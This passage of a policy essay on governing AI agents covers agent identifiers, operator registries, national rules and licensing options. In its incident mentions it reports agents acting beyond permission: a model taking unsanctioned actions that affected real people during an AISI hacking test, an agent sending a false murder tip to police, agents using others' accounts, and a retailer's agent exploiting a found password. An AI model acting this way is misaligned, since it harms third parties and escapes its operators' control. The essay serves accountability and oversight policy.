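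Evaluators can cause incidents too. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A licence that gives evaluators access should therefore bind them to the same logging and shutdown duties as the developer.

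### Agent identifiers and registries

An agent identifier tells a website or another company which agent it is dealing with and who is responsible for it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues argued that without one, an investigator may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Web Bot Auth, a method that Cloudflare and others are developing into an internet standard, works roughly like this:

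1. The company behind the agent publishes a cryptographic key.
2. The agent signs each request to a website with a matching secret key.
3. The website checks the signature against the published key.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests in this way since 2025. A valid signature shows who sent a request, but not whether the sender had permission or whether the action is safe. If the false tip had been signed and the website had been able to read the signature, Philadelphia police could have known that same night whom to call. A signature would have helped Hugging Face much less, because those agents were using other people's accounts. The two companies made the connection when they compared their records and found the same credentials and account in both.

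Some businesses do not want their agents to be recognisable. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. Perplexity has a point, because a shop that can identify agents can also block the ones that compare its prices with a competitor's. A law requiring identifiers would need to address this kind of blocking.

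A public registry of individual agents would be useless because most agents exist only for one task, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them for the July tests alone. Registering operators would be more practical. Each operator could issue its own short-lived identifiers and would be required to keep a list of them. Companies can already buy software for this. Microsoft's Agent 365, announced in November 2025, keeps a register of a company's agents and lets administrators quarantine unapproved ones. Such tools work only on agents that the company's own systems can detect.

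### Government rules on agents

Singapore has the most specific guidance, a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, decide in advance which steps need a person's approval, test agents before using them, and train the people who work with them. Its advice on limits and approvals would have helped both the imaginary retailer and Anthropic.

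The US Commerce Department's CAISI began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which includes work on agents' security and identity. It too is voluntary. After Anthropic's October report, the White House said it would require AI companies to disclose such incidents (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). Trump's AI task force called disclosure of unauthorised agent behaviour "not optional", according to Cross. But courts cannot enforce an announcement unless a statute or regulation makes it a legal duty. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois bind developers but barely apply to companies that only run agents.

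The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, so an operator's duties depend on what the agent is for. An agent that screens job applicants will be high-risk when those rules take effect, and its operator will have to supervise it, keep its logs and suspend it if it presents a serious risk. A retailer's purchasing agent is not high-risk. Retraining a downloaded general-purpose model for that agent would not normally make the retailer a model provider, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as one only if the retraining used more than a third of the original training compute.

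Europe's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets injured individuals claim from the manufacturer without proving fault. The furniture supplier could not use it, because it does not compensate businesses.

China already divides duties between developers and operators. Developers must complete the full assessment and filing, but a company that builds a public service on a model already filed can usually complete a lighter registration with the provincial authorities instead. The service must display the model's name and filing number, which work as a simple identifier. These rules do not cover a company that uses agents only for its own purchasing.

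### Who should hold the licence

Requiring every operator to hold a licence would in theory cover those running downloaded weights. But if a million companies applied and each application took an official ten hours, the regulator would need about 5,600 full-time staff for a year. Courts would be much less likely to treat a million ordinary businesses as closely regulated than a handful of frontier developers. Many small operators would probably never apply, and officials could not easily find them.

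Requiring a licence only for high-risk uses would be far more manageable. The legislature could list uses such as controlling power grids, moving large sums of money and testing other people's computer security. The July test would probably have been on such a list, but nobody would have listed the random browsing that led to the false murder tip. General-purpose agents can also move from a harmless task to a dangerous one without any decision by the operator, as the retailer's agent did when it found the password.

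Putting the duties on developers and hosts would involve the fewest companies, and these companies can stop an agent for thousands of customers at once. This approach would miss models running on private machines, and developers cannot see everything that happens inside an operator's systems. But in both the July and October incidents, the developer was also the operator. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports monitoring developers' internal agents much more strongly than it supports licensing other companies that run agents, such as furniture retailers.

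The best arrangement would have one licence for frontier developers, covering their internal use, and another for a short list of dangerous uses. The dangerous-use licence should apply whether the operator uses a hosted model or downloaded weights. Cloud hosts would not need a licence, but they should have to identify their large customers and be able to suspend a customer's machines when a court or regulator orders it.

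Ordinary operators should have a few general legal duties instead of a licence: keep a record of what their agents did, limit what the agents can spend and access, be able to revoke the agents' passwords, and give the host a contact who answers at weekends. Most of this is cheap, and a company that ignored it would find it harder to defend a lawsuit. A criminal who runs downloaded weights on private machines would ignore all of these duties, so protection against such operators would depend mostly on better security for potential victims and on ordinary police work.
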